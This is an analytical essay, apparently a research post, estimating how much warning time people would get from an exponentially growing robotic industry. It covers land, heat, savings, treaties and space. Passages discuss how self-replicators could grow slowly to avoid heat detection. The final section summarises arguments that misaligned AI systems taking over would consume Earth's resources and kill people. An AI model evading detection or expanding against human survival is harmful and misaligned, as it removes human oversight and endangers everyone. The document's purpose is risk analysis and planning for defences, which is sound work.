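Industry could also get close to its limit before people saw it as a threat. It would be hard to hide, because even 3.6 TW would require solar panels covering an area the size of Portugal. People would more likely see the growth and misjudge it. Each new solar field might have a permit and an owner who pays taxes, and goods would be getting cheaper. In Critch's production web scenario, regulators lose track in this way.

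If solar panels spread evenly over the land, food would run short when they covered about 40% of it. People who became alarmed when panels covered 10% would have two doublings left. That would give them two years if each doubling took a year, or four weeks if each took two weeks. People who recognized the danger late would therefore have only weeks if industry was growing very fast, or if they had missed nearly all of its growth.

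### Heat as an alarm

Very fast growth is hard to hide because it gives off heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated this trade-off between speed and avoiding detection for microscopic robots that eat living things and turn them into more robots. He calls this scenario global ecophagy, though it is often called "gray goo". No one has designed such a robot, but his calculation is useful because he asks how fast it could spread without being detected.

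He estimates that the smallest robot of this kind would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited food and no other obstacles, one robot's descendants could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. The need to spread would slow them, since robots drifting on the wind from a single place would take most of a month to circle the globe. But if someone released robots at a million evenly spaced sites, they could spread across the gaps between the sites in 40 minutes.

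Heat is a much tighter limit. Building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 MJ, as much as burning several kilograms of wood. If the robots consumed the biosphere too quickly, they would overheat it. Freitas calculated the shortest time the last doubling could take at several average surface temperatures, using a simple model in which Earth starts at 8 °C.

| Earth's average temperature | Rise | Shortest last doubling |
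|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | 19 months |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | 4 months |
| 47 °C | 39 °C | 46 days |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | 12 days |

Once the robots reach their maximum heat output, they can no longer grow exponentially. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because it releases twice as much heat and the robots can't release heat any faster. In the 27 °C case, this happens when they have consumed only 0.001% of the biosphere, with about 17 doublings left. Freitas says those doublings would take seven months, but his energy figures give closer to four.

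He concludes that robots slow enough to warm Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish, which is long enough to mount a defense. Faster robots would be hotter and easier to spot, and robots slow enough to avoid being detected by their heat would need many years. He recommends monitoring Earth's whole surface with infrared satellites and testing soil, sea and air samples for the robots.

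The conclusion is too reassuring in one respect, because Freitas's equation assumes that Earth reaches its new temperature at once. In the 4 °C case, the robots release about 10,000 TW of heat. In the two-layer climate model of Smith and colleagues, that would warm the surface by only about 0.4 °C in the first two months, and by 3 °C after 19 months. Freitas expects much of the heat to stay near the plants the robots are eating, where satellites could detect it. His alarm would therefore depend on local hot spots, because the global average temperature would rise too slowly.

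Other readers doubted that people would have time to act. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply, Hal considered robots that double every 100 seconds, release only 1 MJ per kilogram and make no effort to stay cool. As he read the equations, the robots would need only six or seven more doublings, a matter of minutes, to go from a noticeable 4 °C of warming to a lethal 100 °C. The air could not heat up that fast. At the power needed to hold Earth at 100 °C, warming the atmosphere by 1 °C would take almost four hours, so people would have days instead of minutes, which is still a short warning.

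McCluskey pointed out that robots could kill plants and animals without converting them into more robots. Killing takes less energy, so destruction could spread perhaps ten times faster than the rate calculated from the heat limit. He also doubted that detection is the hardest part of the problem, since people can see a wildfire and still fail to put it out.

In Freitas's airborne case, a detector a million times more sensitive would make the warning only four times as long. The robots are specks of solar-powered dust that build copies of themselves from gases in the air, doubling in number about every half hour until they block out the Sun. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust when it blocked 1% of the light, three and a half hours before it blocked nearly all of it. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect the robots when they were a million times scarcer,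 which by the same formula would give 14 hours of warning.

The same trade-off applies to ordinary robots and factories. If a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ to make, an industry that doubles every year uses about 2 watts per kilogram to copy itself, while one that doubles every two weeks uses 57. An infrared satellite could therefore detect the faster industry at 1/26 of the mass, or 4.7 doublings earlier. But those doublings take only nine weeks, far too little to make up for the warning time lost to faster growth.

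Freitas and Merkle expect large machines to copy themselves much more slowly than microscopic ones, so Freitas's figures of minutes and hours don't apply to a robotic industry with mines and smelters. His 20-month figure assumes that the robots multiply slowly enough to limit warming to 4 °C, roughly the amount he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. That figure doesn't apply either if the industry isn't trying to avoid detection, because it would then have no such reason to slow down.

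### Common errors

Many wrong estimates come from combining a doubling time for robots with a number of doublings for energy. Humanoid robot production has been doubling every six months, and at that pace the 8.3 doublings for energy would take about four years. But the number of robots would have to double thirty times to reach Forethought's figure of 10^14, which would take fifteen years at the same pace.

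These figures are lower limits, not forecasts. Binder's 16 days applies to the whole economy only if the production of robots and chips can grow as fast as the power supply. Even the one-year figure assumes that industry reinvests everything it makes. It also assumes, as a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* points out, that industry already has the equipment best suited to growth.

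Mistakes about the starting size usually matter less, but they can lead people to mistake the total growth time for the warning time. Twenty million robots would use about 0.02 TW, and growing from there to panels on all land would take 18 doublings, or 18 years with annual doubling. People would have 18 years of warning only if they recognized the threat when it used half a percent of the world's electricity. If they recognized it at 60 TW, they would have less than seven years.

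The most serious omission is the time governments need to respond. If growth stops only some time after they decide to act, they must decide while industry is still small enough:

latest size for a decision = limit ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

The table uses a limit of 1,400 TW, at which food runs short if industry fills the deserts first.

| Time from decision to end of growth | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 weeks |
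|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,300 TW | 1,200 TW | 310 TW |
| 6 months | 990 TW | 700 TW | 0.17 TW |
| 2 years | 350 TW | 88 TW | Less than 1 watt |

If the robotic industry doubled every year, governments that needed two years to respond could wait until it used 18 times as much energy as the world does now. If it doubled every two weeks, governments that needed six months would have to decide when it used less than 5% as much electricity as the world does now, and those that needed two years would have to act before the industry existed.

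Governments sometimes move quickly. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release. But those controls covered one product from one company under US jurisdiction. International action has taken much longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, but governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol to limit them until 1987.

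Preparing in advance can shorten the time needed to respond. Freitas and Merkle think defenses against self-replicating machines are feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. If that work took two years and began only after the alarm, the defenses would come too late against an industry that doubled every two weeks.

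## Whether the expansion would continue that far

The warning times assume that industry grows until it reaches a limit. For that to happen, its owners would have to keep putting much of its output into growth and would need a use for an industry hundreds of times larger than today's. They would also have to build it on land that people need, without anyone stopping them.

### How much output goes into growth

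People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Binder expects people to invest much more once robots can run the extra factories.

If owners replace whatever wears out and then reinvest a fixed share of the remaining output,

doubling time = shortest doubling time ÷ share reinvested.

With present methods, the shortest doubling time is about ten months, if all output is reinvested. An economy that reinvests half its output doubles in about 20 months, and so does its supply of goods for people.

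| Share reinvested | Doubling time | Time to grow from 19 TW to 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 months | 7 years |
| Half | 20 months | 14 years |
| A fifth | 4.2 years | 35 years |
| A twentieth | 17 years | 140 years |

The United States now adds very roughly a twentieth of its output to its capital, after replacing what wears out. If a fully automated economy added the same share, it would take more than a century to cover the land with solar panels.

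Economists often estimate saving by imagining a planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later. In this approach, called the Ramsey model,

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ η.

The discount rate is how much less the planner cares about each later year, and η measures how fast extra goods lose their value as people get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, when plants are staffed around the clock, this kind of saving lowers the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles in 2.2 years instead of 1.2. Those figures match a discount rate of 10% and an η of 1.5.

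Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such an unusual economy. An arms race would raise saving, but attractive new consumer goods would lower it. Fear of a catastrophe would also lower it, because people who doubt they have a future have less reason to save.

The savings rate matters less during the changeover. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, with a half-year construction lag, the output of utilities doubles in 4.1 years if people save as much as they can without consuming less than today. It takes 4.3 years if they save 50% of GDP and 5.3 years if they save 30%. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed this up, because the economy can't expand its machine factories any faster. The second doubling takes another 1.9, 2.3 and 3.2 years respectively, so low saving slows growth more once the changeover is further along.

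Investors could also lose confidence. Caballero, an economist at MIT, describes an investment boom that depends partly on inflated expectations. The economy settles at a permanently higher level of capital if investors install enough before correcting those expectations, but if they correct them too soon, the transition fails even though the technology works. The machines already built would remain, so a failure might only delay the expansion until the next boom.

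### Who would want so much output

A reader of Binder's first post objected that companies make things because someone eventually wants them. The reader argued that if people stay in control, the economy can't grow faster than their wants, and nobody needs a new car every other day.

Human demand could sustain a lot of growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions. Ten times today's energy use is 190 TW, or 3.3 doublings from today. That is close to the 260 TW at which food would run short if industry built on farmland first, but far below the 1,400 TW limit if industry filled the deserts first.

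Other readers replied that growth doesn't need human customers. One compared the situation to a video game in which the player lands on an alien planet and builds ever larger automated factories. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the native animals want the products. If the animals live on top of something the player needs, the player can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

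The first reader answered that this assumes people have lost control. Someone else replied that people in control could also want unlimited growth, because arms races and attempts to remake the world for an ideology or religion can absorb any amount of output. The first reader considered these special cases rather than the normal course of economic growth.

I think the objection is right about consumers. They need farmland too, and I doubt they would buy so many goods that they had nothing to eat. Growth up to the limits would probably require rivalry between states or companies, or AI systems with goals of their own. But rivalry is common. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its output on the military.

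### Whether governments could hold it back

Binder's argument about regulation applies to restraint in general, since countries that allowed the robots would soon outproduce those that banned them. Even if the United States and China both refused to allow the robots, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing them and the AI to run them.

The gap would open quickly. With annual doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. The other would be twice as large after two years and seven times as large after five. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

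This explains why a country might be afraid to stop, but a single country would run out of land long before the world did. The United States and China each have about 6% of the world's land. If either covered its territory with Binder's thin panels, it would have about 370 TW of power, 4.3 doublings above what the whole world uses now. To grow further, it would need nuclear power, the sea, space or other countries' land. Its neighbors could refuse to give up their land, but they would be facing an industry about twenty times the size of today's world economy.

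A treaty would therefore work best if countries signed it early. It could limit the area of solar fields or the total power that industry uses, and satellites could check both far more easily than inspectors could check AI software. If one country broke the treaty when its automated industry was a hundredth of the size of everyone else's, it would need 6.6 doublings to catch up, assuming the others stood still. The other countries would have more than six years to respond if that industry doubled every year, but only three months if it doubled every two weeks.

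Restrictions on advanced chips and on ASML's machines for making them could also slow a country down while it still had to import them. But the restrictions would have less effect once the country had its own chip plants, or if older chips were good enough for most robots. If one server really can do the mental work of 130 people, even a modest stockpile of advanced chips would last for several doublings.

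Ordinary property rights would do little to protect food supplies. At 40 watts per square metre, a hectare of panels generates about 3,500 megawatt-hours a year, worth $175,000 at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A US farmer pays roughly $400 a year to rent a hectare of cropland. Even if electricity became 99% cheaper, the panels would bring in four times the rent, before subtracting the cost of building them. Many landowners would sell, and people who own no land would have to compete with industry for the remaining land. Laws that reserve farmland for food would protect them better.

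Voters might well demand such laws. A commenter on *On eating the Sun*, a post about dismantling the Sun for its resources, expects even a vaguely democratic system to refuse expansion on that scale, because most people will want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies. The commenter thinks that much expansion would more likely require something like a fanatical dictatorship.

However, full automation could weaken democracy. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave citizens some power over their rulers. A government with automated factories and weapons would not need them for either, much as rulers with oil wells can already ignore their people. Voters would therefore have the most influence before robots replaced them.

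### Building on the Moon or in orbit

Space has far more sunlight than Earth, and nobody lives there. In an orbit with constant sunshine, one of Binder's panels would produce about 270 watts per square metre, compared with 40 on the ground. But today's rockets burn roughly 400 MJ of fuel for each kilogram they carry to low orbit, about ten times the energy used to make a kilogram of panel. A panel in orbit would take almost two days to generate the energy used to make and launch it, while a panel on the ground would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

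The two-day figure leaves out the energy needed to build the rockets and deliver the power. Factories on Earth would have to receive that power by radio beam, losing some on the way, and the power they used would still end up as heat there. Factories in orbit would need machinery and materials from the ground. If a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ to make, launching it raises the total to 500 MJ.

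Rockets are also scarce. Enough panels to supply 3.6 TW from orbit would weigh about 1.3 million tons, hundreds of times what all the world's rockets now carry in a year.

A factory on the Moon could avoid most launches by using local materials, but it would start very small. In the model by Metzger's group, lunar industry reaches 40,000 tons and then triples every year. If it used 8 watts per kilogram, like the first equipment the group would send, 40,000 tons would use about 0.3 GW. Reaching today's world energy use of 19 TW would take almost 16 more doublings, or ten years at that rate. An industry on Earth that started at 19 TW and doubled annually would cover all the land in a little over eight years.

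Builders in a hurry would therefore start on Earth. They might turn to space sooner if governments closed off enough land, or if industry on Earth grew large enough to launch a much bigger seed. Starting with a million tons on the Moon would shorten the ten years to about seven.

### What sparing land would cost

Suppose an industry leaves part of the land to people, fills the rest, and then continues growing at the same rate at sea or in space. It enters that next stage smaller than it would have been, so it reaches every later size a fixed time late:

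delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share of land spared)).

| Land spared | Share of all land | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-fifths of cropland | 6.6% | 1.2 months | 1.4 days |
| All cropland | 11% | 2 months | 2.4 days |
| Cropland and pasture | 33% | 7 months | 8 days |
| Half of all land | 50% | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Nine-tenths of all land | 90% | 40 months | 7 weeks |

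Three-fifths of today's cropland could feed everyone if people ate the crops directly and shared them. Sparing that land to avoid mass starvation might delay industry by only about five weeks if it doubles every year. This estimate assumes all land is equally useful to industry. If industry could not expand beyond the land, then instead of being delayed, it would permanently lose the use of the spared cropland.

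Keeping the climate bearable could mean forgoing more growth. Solar panels on half the land would still warm Earth by roughly 2.5 °C. A fusion-powered industry limited to 1 °C of added warming would have to stop at 610 TW on Earth instead of 6,000 TW. It would lose 3.3 doublings, or 40 months of growth at one doubling a year, unless it could move to space sooner.

Published guesses of the delay are shorter. In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares, one commenter guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow development by "more like a month than a year". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect AI to advance extremely fast, and the commenter thinks their views would imply a delay of hours or days. If industry doubled every year, sparing 5.6% of the land, about half of today's cropland, would delay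 it by a month. If it doubled every two weeks, sparing 78% would cause the same delay. Faster growth would therefore give people less warning, but it would also shorten the delay from sparing any given share of the land.

### Whether AI systems would spare people

If AI systems took power and ran the industry, people's survival could depend on whether those systems would accept the delay. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems would not. They say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

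Their argument applies even to an AI that neither hates people nor cares about the physical world. Another supplement, *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, compares such an AI to people who mine. Humans have no inborn desire for what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig giant pits because metal is useful for things they do want. An AI that cared only about computation would likewise want matter for chips and energy to run and cool them. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares adds that an AI might want to get rid of people to stop them from building a rival.

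Speed plays little part in this argument, because if an AI can always use more resources and doesn't care about people, slower growth only postpones their deaths. Yudkowsky accepts that the AI would give up very little by sparing them. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collects by 0.000000045%. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would not hand over just because he could afford to.

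In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers people more likely to survive, though he calls the piece low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He also thinks that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually collect from space, so even a very weak preference for human survival might be enough for them to accept the delay.

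Survival could still be grim, because an AI might keep people in shelters while it destroyed the biosphere around them. Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's total.

He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a weak motive to keep people alive at 85%. They might care slightly about people, or expect another civilization to reward them for sparing humanity. He gives a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, so the chance that AIs have one and it is enough is about 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people,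 he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over.

Most of the disagreement is about the 85% chance that AIs would care even a little. One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put that chance at 10–15% at most. Using 15% in the same calculation lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%. Nobody has data to show which number is closer, and better estimates of the doubling time would not help much.

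Speed matters more in Greenblatt's exceptions. An AI that strongly preferred results now might not accept even a month's delay, and several AIs in an industrial race might each try to avoid falling behind. Suppose one of two equally large rivals stopped growing for a month to build shelters. It would end up 6% smaller than the other if they doubled every year, but less than a quarter of the other's size if they doubled every two weeks.
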